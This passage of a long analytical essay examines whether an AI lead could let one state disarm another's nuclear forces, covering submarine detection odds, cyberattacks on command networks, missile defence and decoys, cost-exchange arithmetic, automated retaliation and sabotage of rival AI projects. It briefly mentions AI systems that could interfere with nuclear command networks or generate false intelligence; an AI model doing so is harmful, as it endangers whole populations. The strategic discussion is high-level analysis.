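| 90% | 66% | 28% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 96% | 89% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 90% |

Asia Times reports a forecast by the engineer David Stupples that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. It also mentions Chinese articles claiming that a sensor network could reduce the survivability of enemy submarines to 5%. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, reply that this would take several layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on how each submarine sounds. Even if the 5% figure were right, a fleet of 12 submarines would have a 46% chance of at least one surviving, assuming each submarine's chance was independent.

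The table is less comforting for a country with a small force. Submarines in port are easy to find, so only the ones at sea count. If France has only one at sea, an attacker with a 90% chance of finding each submarine has a 90% chance of finding them all. A complete first strike is difficult against a state whose forces are hidden in many separate places, but a minimum force may have very few.

It is also generous to assume that each submarine's chance of being found is independent of the others'. The Soviet submarines of the 1970s were noisy for the same reasons and passed through the same gap, so what worked against one worked against the others. A breakthrough in sensing could also expose many submarines at once. Pimpale's most speculative example is detecting neutrinos, which reactors emit in huge numbers and no shielding can stop. A small enough neutrino detector could expose every nuclear-powered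 submarine, however quiet. Nobody knows whether one is possible, and one of today's large detectors contains 50,000 tons of water.

Suppose the average chance of finding each of the 12 targets is still 90%, but Norland's search depends on one new method. There is an 80% chance that the method works, in which case Norland finds each target with 99% probability. If it doesn't work, the probability is 54%. The chance of finding all 12 is now 71% instead of 28%. In the extreme case, where the method exposes either every submarine or none, the chance is 90%.

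Having several kinds of weapon, as the US Navy wanted, still helps Sund, but it may offer less protection than it seems to. Pimpale would use the same radar satellites to look for submarine wakes and for trucks, and a general lead in AI research would improve Norland's chances against all of Sund's weapons at once.

Norland's leaders would still have to believe the numbers. If the method failed completely, all 12 submarines would survive, and Norland would suffer the full retaliation it was trying to prevent. Lalwani asks whether a president who was told that an AI system knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon would accept that without question. Norland could check some of the numbers in peacetime by following submarines for months and comparing its records with their returns to port, as the US Navy could, but it could never rehearse the attack itself.

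Doubt affects the defender too. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, argues that AI that could reliably locate mobile launchers or submarines might erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate, and so make striking first more tempting. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes the same pressure as a choice between using weapons and losing them. Sund's leaders could feel this pressure even if Norland's system didn't work, as long as they thought it might.

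### Cutting the command networks

Norland could keep a submarine from retaliating without finding it, by blocking the order to fire. Wohlstetter saw this weakness in Polaris before its first patrol. Only very low radio frequencies reach a submerged submarine, and the large transmitters that send them are easy to locate. Pimpale concludes that an attacker could probably delay retaliation from submarines. He thinks it would be much harder to cut off missile silos, because a country can connect them with many buried cables.

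AI could help an attacker most directly through software. Command networks depend on a lot of old code, which almost certainly contains flaws, and AI has become very good at finding them. Pimpale cites Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as an example. He doubts that an attacker could simply take over a warning system, but thinks the attacker could confuse the system, slow it down or make officers distrust it.

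Even a short delay could prevent a government from launching its silo-based missiles before an attack hits them. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and less if a submarine fires it from nearby. To launch on warning, the government has to detect the attack, alert its leaders, reach a decision and transmit the order within that time.

But these networks are among the best protected anywhere, and they contain many systems. Lalwani counts more than 150 in the American one, including satellites, radars, aircraft and command posts. Shanahan writes that the US Air Force alone owns over 100. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, so knowing where they are doesn't help an attacker much. Many systems have no connection to the internet, although malware has infected offline computers before.

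An attacker would also have trouble knowing whether its malware worked. Testing it on the real network would risk detection, and the attacker knows too little about the network to build a good copy. The longer the attacker keeps hidden access, the more time the defender has to find it. If Sund found Norland's software inside its nuclear command system, it might well conclude that an attack was coming.

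States have also planned for losing contact with their leaders. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort" with the prime minister's instructions in case a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Winter-Levy describes it as designed to retaliate automatically, but Pimpale writes that it passes the authority to launch to officers in a bunker, and that Soviet planners considered full automation but rejected it as too dangerous. On either account, an attacker that killed the leaders in Moscow could still have faced retaliation.

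Cutting the networks alone is therefore a poor way to disarm a state, because it delays retaliation without preventing it. It is more dangerous when combined with the other methods, because a few hours without communications could give Norland time to hunt for launchers and submarines that it missed in the first attack. A small state may also have far fewer backups than the United States or Russia. It could easily write the equivalent of a letter of last resort, but it would then be trusting a submarine's officers to judge correctly, without any contact with home, whether the country had been destroyed.

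Sund could also create new weaknesses by putting AI into its command system. Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into these systems. Participants at a Federation of American Scientists roundtable in February 2026 said AI was already part of some components. The two accounts may differ mostly over what counts as direct, since Kristensen and Korda also describe the current uses as mainly support. Shanahan worries more that AI in ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems will influence nuclear decisions without leaders realising it. An enemy could feed such systems false data or fake a message from a political leader, and people in a crisis tend to trust machines too much.

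### Intercepting what is launched

Missile defence has to detect a launch, track objects that travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them, usually within half an hour. By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors to defend its territory against long-range missiles, and each has a 55% chance of success. If it fires four at each incoming warhead, it has a 96% chance of stopping that warhead, provided the four interceptors fail independently. The 44 interceptors are then enough for 11 warheads, with a 63% chance of stopping them all. A twelfth warhead would arrive unopposed, so an attacker can get through by launching more warheads than the defence has interceptors to cover, which is called saturation.

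Decoys make saturation easier. Without air resistance in space, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and it can look much like one to radar. Suppose 20 of Sund's warheads survive Norland's attack, and Sund launches them with 80 decoys. If Norland can't tell the decoys from the warheads, it has 100 targets to shoot at instead of 20.

AI could help a good deal here by combining data from several sensors to pick out the real warheads. If Norland's system correctly identifies 90% of the warheads and 90% of the decoys, it ignores 72 of the decoys and fires at only 26 objects. But it mistakes two real warheads for decoys, so Norland never fires at them and they arrive. The system also has to learn what Sund's decoys look like, and Sund can hide them or deliberately behave differently in tests.

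Norland would do better to destroy the missiles while their engines are still burning, before they release any decoys. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes space-based interceptors, which are satellites designed to ram missiles during this phase. Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so most of them are over the wrong part of the world at any given time. Suppose one in fifty is close enough to Sund's launch sites when the missiles launch. With one interceptor for each missile, Norland would need 500 in orbit to stop ten missiles launched together, and 5,000 to stop a hundred.

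Trump's Golden Dome programme is supposed to include interceptors of this kind. *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) describes a vast constellation that does not exist yet. The programme's first large-scale tests focused mostly on software and command and control, according to *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (DefenseScoop, 2026). SpaceX and Northrop Grumman have also completed ground tests, according to *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests* (Mullick, 2026).

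Money is the more immediate problem. Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026) reported in August that Golden Dome had committed nine-tenths of its funding. The head of the programme warned that it would probably end without more money, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* (2026). Cheaper launches would not solve this, because analysts expect the interceptors to cost more than launching them, according to Albon's *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025). Winter-Levy mentions a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

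The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a shield with a fairly modest purpose, which is to protect against attacks by rogue states and against decapitation (an attempt to kill a country's leaders). Russia and China still have some reason to worry about it, because even a modest shield is useful after a first strike.

Pimpale thinks missile defence would make a disarming strike practical, because it would allow the attacker to miss a few weapons. He imagines thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space. The formula for a minimum force supports his reasoning, though not his numbers. If half of Sund's 200 warheads survived an attack today and 80% of those got through, 80 would land.

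| Norland improves | Share that survives | Share that gets through | Warheads that land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 80 |
| Only its ability to find weapons | 10% | 80% | 16 |
| Only its missile defence | 50% | 20% | 20 |
| Both | 10% | 20% | 4 |

Either improvement alone leaves Sund with more than the ten warheads it needs to meet Bundy's standard, but the two together do not. An analyst who examines submarines, trucks and interceptors separately could therefore find each of them safe enough and miss the danger. These figures are averages, though, and the actual outcome would depend partly on luck. If one of Sund's submarines escapes with 50 warheads and launches them together, Norland's defences face a much larger salvo than the averages in the table suggest.

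Sund could also use weapons that avoid the shield. Hypersonic weapons can manoeuvre, and Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that supposedly travels thousands of miles under water. Interceptors in space can't stop a torpedo. These alternatives are slower or harder to build than ordinary missiles, but they make it unlikely that missile defence could ever protect Norland completely.

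### How much depends on the pace of invention

A forecast that submarines will be safe for 20 years depends on an assumption about how much science will advance in that time. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes what would follow if AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, though it offers this as a scenario and not a prediction. A century of progress would then take a decade. Before the last of the twelve planned US Columbia-class missile submarines first went to sea, sensing would be fifty years beyond what planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

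At that rate, the progress that Stefanick expects over 20 years would take two years. His estimate and Sanchez's "coming decades" depend on invention continuing at something like today's pace, as does Winter-Levy's expectation that each new method of detection will meet a countermeasure. Lalwani says that a very fast takeoff in AI could change their conclusions. Pimpale, who gives two to four years, assumes that AI will greatly speed up both research and production.

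Some of the obstacles don't depend on the pace of research. Seawater will still absorb radio waves, magnetic signals will still weaken with the cube of distance, and satellites will still spend most of their time over the wrong place. Faster research can find ways around such limits, or show that no way around them exists. AI's ability to sort warheads from decoys, or submarines from noise, is limited partly by physics and partly by the current state of the art, so those limits protect retaliatory forces less reliably.

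AI has already made discoveries in mathematics and physics, so we shouldn't assume that research on sensors will continue at its old speed. But unlike a mathematical proof, a new way to detect submarines has to work at sea, in bad weather, against crews who are trying to hide, and Pimpale accepts that even unlimited AI would have to wait for experiments. A tenfold acceleration therefore seems much less likely for undersea sensing than for software.

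Stefanick's argument has another weakness that would matter even with a smaller acceleration. He expects sensing to improve in parallel in the United States, China and Russia, so that each can use the new technology to protect its own submarines. But if Norland led in AI, it would have the new sensors first, and Sund would have to try to hide its submarines from them using the old ones.

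## Whether a weaker state could keep up, and in time

If Norland learned to find or intercept more of Sund's weapons, Sund could respond by building more of them. Whether this would work depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is the cost of cancelling a weapon divided by the cost of adding it. In Pimpale's hypothetical example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the ratio is 10 and the defender has to spend $10 for every $1 its rival spends on missiles. If AI lets the defender build the interceptor for $100,000, the ratio falls to 0.1 and the defender has to spend only 10 cents for every $1.

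### When a smaller budget is enough

Suppose Sund spends *x* on missiles that cost *c* each, Norland spends *y* on interceptors, and the cost-exchange ratio is *R*. Each interceptor then costs *R* × *c*. Sund adds *x* / *c* missiles and Norland can cancel *y* / (*R* × *c*) of them, so some get through if

*x* / *c* > *y* / (*R* × *c*), or equivalently *R* > *y* / *x*

Sund therefore keeps its floor as long as the cost-exchange ratio is higher than Norland's budget divided by Sund's. For $200 million, Sund gets 200 missiles. If Norland spends five times as much and the ratio is 10, it gets 100 interceptors, and 100 missiles get through. At a ratio of 0.1, Sund loses even if Norland spends only $200 million, because that buys 2,000 interceptors, or ten for each missile.

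Sund needs a little more than this if a certain number of warheads, *K*, must arrive. With one warhead on each missile, it has to spend at least

*x* = *K* × *c* + *y* / *R*

The first term is an absolute floor, because it doesn't depend on Norland. The second is a relative floor, equal to 1/*R* of what Norland spends. For ten warheads to get through against $1 billion of interceptors, Sund must spend $110 million if *R* is 10, but slightly over $10 billion if *R* is 0.1. If Sund's weapons are extremely hard to cancel, as submarines that nobody can find would be, *R* is very large and the second term is close to zero. Sund then needs little more than the absolute floor that advocates of minimum deterrence promise.

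### How far AI could cut costs

Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by about a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, but the interceptor in his example becomes a hundred times cheaper, falling from $10 million to $100,000. The table shows how much this difference matters if only Norland's costs fall.

| Norland's costs fall to | Price of an interceptor | Cost-exchange ratio | What Norland must spend to cancel $200 million of missiles |
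|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $10 million | 10 | $2 billion |
| One third | $3.3 million | 3.3 | $667 million |
| One tenth | $1 million | 1 | $200 million |
| One hundredth | $100,000 | 0.1 | $20 million |

A tenfold cut would still be enough to defeat any state with a smaller budget than Norland's, so Sund would be in trouble without the hundredfold cut.

Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show that a tenfold cut in costs is plausible. Research and development makes up 28 to 48% of their spending, administration (such as legal work and sales) 21 to 22%, and making and launching products the remaining 31 to 51%. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require the cost of making and launching products to fall by between two-thirds and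 four-fifths.

Pimpale answers that part of the production cost is also office work, such as quality control and test engineering, and that bought-in parts include the suppliers' own research costs. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its physical components may be worth only a few thousand. Much of the price pays for design and testing, and the maker has to recover those costs from a small number of sales. Military products also carry extra costs for paperwork and security clearances.

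But a small rocket company's research share is a poor guide to the cost of a very large programme. If Norland builds 100,000 interceptors, it spreads the research cost over all of them, and most of the remaining cost is materials, factories and launches. AI reduces these costs least unless robots improve too, and Pimpale's forecast is designed not to rely on better robots. Mass production would make each interceptor cheaper, but Norland wouldn't need an AI lead for that. On this evidence, a twofold or threefold cost reduction from AI seems fairly safe to assume, and a tenfold reduction is possible but much less certain.

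The price of one interceptor can also be misleading. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay about AI and deterrence, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to be sure of destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, because most of them would be over the wrong place. Even at $100,000 each, 1,600 interceptors would cost $160 million. If the missile cost $20 million, the ratio would be 8, which still favours the weaker side. But if Norland could also destroy nine-tenths of Sund's missiles before launch, Sund would have to buy ten missiles for each one it could fire. That would divide the ratio by ten, though Norland would also have to pay for the attack.

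AI could lower Sund's costs too. If it cuts Norland's costs to a tenth and Sund's to a third, the ratio falls from 10 to 3 instead of to 1. A ratio of 3 would be enough for Sund if Norland spent twice as much, but an AI lead could also make Norland much richer. If Norland's budget grew from two to six times Sund's, Sund would lose at that ratio.

### Whether countermeasures would arrive in time

A countermeasure that Sund can afford doesn't help if it arrives too late. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* attributes the survival of nuclear deterrence partly to luck, but mostly to slow technical progress, which gave rivals time to protect their forces after each advance. According to the essay, the United States would have been strongly tempted to attack if it had suddenly acquired a modern intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had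 no nuclear submarines. The essay predicts that AI will produce jumps of this size by automating military research.

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that defence planning depends on how fast a country develops its weapons and how fast science gives its adversaries new options, and that AI will cause these two speeds to stop matching. American shipbuilders formally began the first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and should finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead usually take about ten years. Science can now move much faster. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of computer predictions of the most difficult protein structures rose from roughly 14% to 32%. At that pace, they would have matched the accuracy of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system, in the 2070s.

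Predicting a protein's structure is mainly a computing problem, and researchers can compare the prediction with laboratory measurements. Generous and colleagues think AI will do especially well on problems whose answers are cheap to check, because AI can generate and test a thousand code-breaking methods for a few hundred dollars. They also include new ways to identify underwater vehicles in this group, but it's doubtful that these belong there, because a navy has to test a new sensor at sea.

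The political scientist James Fearon is more sceptical about sudden military leaps. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection about competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as people can. Even if an AI system has a brilliant idea for a new weapon, Norland still has to build factories, settle thousands of small design and policy decisions, and train its forces, so Fearon thinks there will almost always be a lag before the idea can be used.

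The lag helps Sund only if its own response is quicker. The table uses invented times to show when Sund would be exposed.

| Norland's new system takes | Sund notices after | Sund's response | The response takes | Result for Sund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2 years | New submarines | 7 years | Ready 1 year early |
| 3 years | 1 year | New submarines | 7 years | Exposed for 5 years |
| 3 years | 1 year | Decoys and covered roads | 6 months | Ready 18 months early |
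| 3 years | 3 years | Decoys and covered roads | 6 months | Exposed for 6 months |

So a faster Norland defeats the slow countermeasures, though not every countermeasure, and submarines are among the slowest. The last row shows why secrecy matters. Better software for interpreting data from existing satellites is much easier to hide than thousands of new satellites.

Countermeasures have also come late before. While the US Navy could follow Soviet missile submarines, the Soviet Union had to rely on its land-based missiles. Sund may not be able to respond quickly to each new threat, so it should have several kinds of weapon before it needs them.

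Fearon thinks a state has many ways to do this even without advanced AI. He mentions decoys, missiles that change course at random, and command systems with no outside connection. A colleague suggested to him that Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal, and the United States in Lake Superior, where enemy navies couldn't reach them. American missile defences already seem to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, its nuclear torpedo. Generous and colleagues recommend preparing many different ways to retaliate, including ones the United States has developed but never deployed. They acknowledge that this could start a destabilizing arms race.

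Fearon cites North Korea as evidence that a large economic lead matters little against a nuclear state. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but he considers it quite secure against invasion. However, its large conventional force close to Seoul may also deter invasion, and no rival has yet had an AI lead large enough to test the claim. The cost-exchange rule suggests that Fearon is right as long as retaliation remains much cheaper than stopping it.

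*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a deterrent mostly gives a state time, which is useful only if the state can develop or deploy advanced AI itself. It predicts that China will keep up well enough to make an American first strike unacceptably risky. Russia has many more warheads than China but, in the essay's view, almost no ability to compete in AI, so its economy and forces would gradually become obsolete unless a country such as China helped it. Small nuclear states would be the easiest to disarm. The essay seems right that having some AI of one's own is important, but it moves rather quickly from falling behind economically to losing independence. A state can be poor and have little influence abroad while its rivals still consider it too dangerous to attack.

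### More weapons and faster launches

Sund's simplest option is to build more of the same weapons. Pimpale agrees that this would work for a while, since Norland would have to enlarge its own forces until it was again confident of destroying or stopping all of Sund's weapons. After that, whether it keeps working depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is unfavorable to Sund if each new missile costs more to build than Norland must spend to counter it.

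Launch on warning is much cheaper, because it can save Sund's missiles in silos without Sund buying more. China has begun to build this capability. According to a Pentagon report described by the Arms Control Association, China launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024, which indicated that it could fire many silo-based missiles rapidly.

Launch on warning might lead Sund to respond to an attack that isn't happening. Suppose its warning system produces one serious false alarm every ten years, and officers recognise 99% of them in time. The chance of at least one mistaken launch in 50 years is about 5%. If shorter warning times reduce the share they recognise to 90%, the chance rises to about 41%. Launch on warning may also fail to save the silos. Pimpale notes that a submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

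AI can help officers check alarms, but it can also create false ones. CNN reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) that during the war with Iran that spring, an intelligence report falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces began planning a response before the claim turned out to be false. The report wasn't a warning of a nuclear attack, and there was time to find the mistake, but there might not have been with only ten minutes to decide.

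A government may also have trouble telling who is responsible for an apparent attack. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese experts in a joint dialogue warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. Washington or Beijing could then have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

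If Sund fears that an attack would kill its leaders, it might automate retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz explain in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that this would remove a familiar reason for doubting a nuclear threat, because a computer would carry out the threat even if doing so were suicidal. They tested the effect on more than 100 British members of Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened to use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. Some respondents read that a person would decide whether to carry out the threat, and others read that an automated system would decide.

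Members of the public were 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat. Members of Parliament were nine points more likely to support backing down, though on average they didn't find the automated threat more believable. The result for the public is stronger. If each member of Parliament saw only one version, each group had only about 50 people, and a nine-point difference between groups that small could easily be due to chance.

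The experiment also tests a different use of automation from the one Sund needs. Russia was threatening to start a nuclear war to protect a conquest. That threat is hard to believe, so automation could make it more believable. A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack is already fairly credible. For Sund, the main benefit would be that someone or something could still order retaliation if its leaders were dead. Automation wouldn't help if Norland had destroyed the weapons, and it would add risks of malfunction and hacking. Sund also couldn't easily prove that the system existed, since showing Norland the code might reveal how to defeat it. Instructions left with submarine officers would solve much of the problem and keep a human involved.

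Schwartz and Horowitz want a legally binding ban on automated launch, although they admit that verifying one might be impossible. They think better-protected retaliatory forces would also help, by giving states less reason to automate launch.

### Sabotaging the rival's AI

Sund could instead try to stop Norland from gaining such a large lead. In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that if one great power tried to gain a monopoly on very powerful AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, either by secretly corrupting the training of its AI models or by physically attacking its data centres. They expected the threat of sabotage to discourage anyone from trying, and called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War.

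Mazarr, an analyst at RAND, replies in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the comparison is wrong. Both sides were deterred in the Cold War because neither could gain by striking first, but under MAIM each side must always be ready to strike first. Mazarr also doubts that the threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious point at which to attack, since AI improves in many small steps and outsiders can't see all of them.

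Deciding when to attack is particularly difficult for Sund. An early attack would risk war over a lead that might never become dangerous. But Pimpale points out that once the lead is large, Norland will already have trained the AI systems that matter, so sabotage will do little good.

Sabotage also depends on the target's level of security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that AI projects must be secure enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the technology, but insecure enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. Norland has a strong incentive to make its projects too secure for Sund to sabotage. If it succeeds, Sund will have only physical attacks left, which are much more likely to start a war.

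States might still end up sabotaging each other even though both would be better off without it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. Suppose each economy grows by 4% if neither country sabotages. If only one does, it grows by 5% and its victim by 1%. If both do, each grows by 2%. Each country will then choose sabotage, and both will end up with 2% instead of 4%. (The numbers are invented, but the structure is Root's.)

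In Root's models, adding powerful new weapons or the option of a pre-emptive attack makes the conflict worse. Playing the game repeatedly also makes it worse, even though repetition often helps people cooperate. But the models assume two players that can do comparable damage. Sund might be unable to do much damage to Norland's data centres while its own remained easy targets.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a state that believes AGI would let its rival dominate it has an incentive to start a preventive war before the rival develops it, especially if the rival can't convincingly promise not to use AGI in this way. Norland could therefore reduce the risk of sabotage by limiting what it could do with its lead, for example by not building the interceptors that a first strike would require.

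### Treaties and riding out the transition

A treaty could make such a promise more convincing. Pimpale suggests limits on satellite constellations, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but he thinks the leading state would have no reason to agree. In his view, arms control has worked only when it imposed similar burdens on both sides.

AI would be especially hard to limit. In their essay for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that the military and civilian uses of AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to examine a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose requiring special hardware or digital watermarks to distinguish military AI systems from civilian ones, with a "cartel" of leading states and companies enforcing the standards. Satellites and interceptors are much easier to count, so a treaty limiting them would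 probably be more useful to Sund than one that tried to limit algorithms.

Pimpale may also underestimate what Sund can offer Norland. If Sund adopts launch on warning or automates retaliation, its mistakes endanger Norland's cities. Norland might accept a limit on interceptors if Sund agreed to keep its missiles under slower human control. Root likewise finds that shared risks, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it, could create conditions for cooperation. But such an offer can sound like blackmail, and Norland might respond by trying even harder to disarm Sund.

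Diplomacy on AI in nuclear arsenals has made little progress so far. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but no official talks followed. When Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they called for further dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The announced results didn't include AI in nuclear arsenals, according to Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي* (2026).

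A government can prepare for a rival's AI lead without the rival's consent. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever happens in the race to AGI, rather than to win the race or slow it down. It is similar to protecting a nuclear force so that it can ride out an attack.

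Mazarr proposes something similar, with more emphasis on restraint. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also improve its intelligence about the other's projects, and disperse and protect its own data centres and infrastructure. Mazarr expects this to work because AI will improve gradually and unevenly, so neither country will suddenly gain a complete advantage.

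Sund could copy the cheaper parts of these strategies, such as dispersing its forces, burying its communication cables and disconnecting its command systems from other networks. These measures don't threaten Norland and are useful even if the feared AI breakthrough never comes. But Frelinger, Mueller and Mazarr are advising a country that already has a leading AI industry. Mazarr's plan includes investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind, which Sund may not be able to afford. Without allies or access to good AI, Sund may survive the early years of Norland's lead, but its protective measures may then become outdated.

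### Acting on fear before the technology exists

A state may choose among these options long before its rival can disarm it. On 23 November 2026 the New York Times published Chris Buckley's review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. According to the summary of the review in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026), Chinese military researchers worry that AI could help the United States detect, track and strike China's missiles before China can retaliate.

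Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI and other technologies could cut the time the United States needs to make a nuclear decision, usually 15 to 30 minutes, to 90 seconds or less. The Chinese fear is that a faster American decision would leave China less time to respond. According to Al Bayan, Chinese leaders would then have to choose between launching on warning and risking the loss of their whole arsenal.

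The review is evidence of what researchers fear, but those researchers don't decide China's policy. Noude (2026), in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*, points out that the review doesn't show that AI can already find Chinese missiles and contains no official statement from Beijing. However, a scholar at Tsinghua University told the Times that the risks weigh heavily in Beijing's calculations.

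The fear also predates the current AI boom. The Jamestown Foundation cites Chinese articles from 2018 and 2019 that warned about precise conventional weapons and better American tracking of missiles. AI and the American lead in advanced chips have made the fear worse.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. It compared this with the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. CSET checked the Chinese claims against public reporting, which would miss secret American programmes, so some may be less exaggerated than they seem.

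An exaggerated threat can still change how many weapons a state wants. Sund set its minimum at 25 warheads by assuming that half would survive an attack. If Sund's planners think Norland's AI system might reduce that share to one in twenty, Norland could cause Sund to increase its arsenal tenfold, to 250, even if the system doesn't work. The planners may ask for that many even if they consider such a reduction unlikely, because being wrong could mean losing the country.

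Pimpale expects several reactions from states that merely believe AI will weaken their deterrents, including larger arsenals, shorter decision times and attacks on rivals' AI and chip industries. According to Noude, the Times suggests that China may become less willing to limit its arsenal. It is hard to know how much of this has already happened, because China decided on its current build-up years before today's AI models existed.

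Mazarr, writing before the Times review, found Chinese experts much calmer. He concluded from most reports that they saw AI competition as gradual and didn't expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. Both accounts may be accurate, since an expert can be relaxed about AI's effect on the economy and still worry about what it means for missile silos.

Some Chinese researchers also worry about relying on AI themselves. Two military institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false data in a crisis. Noude quotes Philip Reiner, head of the Institute for Security and Technology in California, on a related concern. Reiner said nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will shape everything leaders rely on to decide whether to launch.

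Scholars disagree about whether faster AI development would make these fears more dangerous. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which countries can't tell how capable their rivals' AI is. She argues that a faster and more open race could therefore be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed encourages companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends heavily on the race being open, because a fast, secret race would leave Sund with the same uncertainty and less time to respond.

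Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely, even if AI improves its chances, because leaders could never test the whole operation and would rarely gain enough to justify the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. If Sund's leaders believe Norland can disarm them, they may prepare to launch early. Norland will see the preparations by satellite, and its leaders may then decide waiting is too dangerous, even if they know their own system would miss some of Sund's missiles.

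## Whether the precedents apply to people and states without nuclear weapons

North Korea's nuclear weapons help protect it from much stronger states, but they do nothing to protect North Koreans from their own government. A United Nations inquiry concluded in 2014 that the government was committing crimes against humanity, and its arsenal makes outside intervention even less likely. The government has also tied the weapons to its own survival. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike automatically if an attack endangered the command system for its nuclear forces. Nuclear weapons provide a minimum of security to whoever controls them, and more than half of the world's people live in states that have none.

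Sund was safe because it could do Norland a harm that Norland could not prevent and that outweighed anything Norland could gain. A population or a non-nuclear state could do the same without warheads if it could impose some other loss, or withhold something the stronger side needs, and the stronger side had no way around it. Roughly, the stronger side will hold back if

chance that the weaker side acts × loss it would cause × share of the loss that the stronger side can't avoid > what the stronger side would gain

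Suppose a government would gain $5 billion by abolishing pensions, and a general strike would cost it $40 billion. If it thinks a strike is 50% likely, its expected loss is $20 billion, so it leaves pensions alone. If AI can do nine-tenths of the strikers' work, the expected loss falls to $2 billion and the government abolishes pensions, although the citizens are as angry and as well organised as before.

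Populations also find it harder to act than states do. A submarine crew can retaliate even if most of the country is dead, but a labour strike needs huge numbers of people to trust each other and take part. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an online essay, notes that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance by 2019, which makes organisers easier to find. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon writes that advanced AI would help small groups spread distrust and so make collective action harder. AI could help people organise too, but a government can usually afford more of it.

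### What a population can withhold

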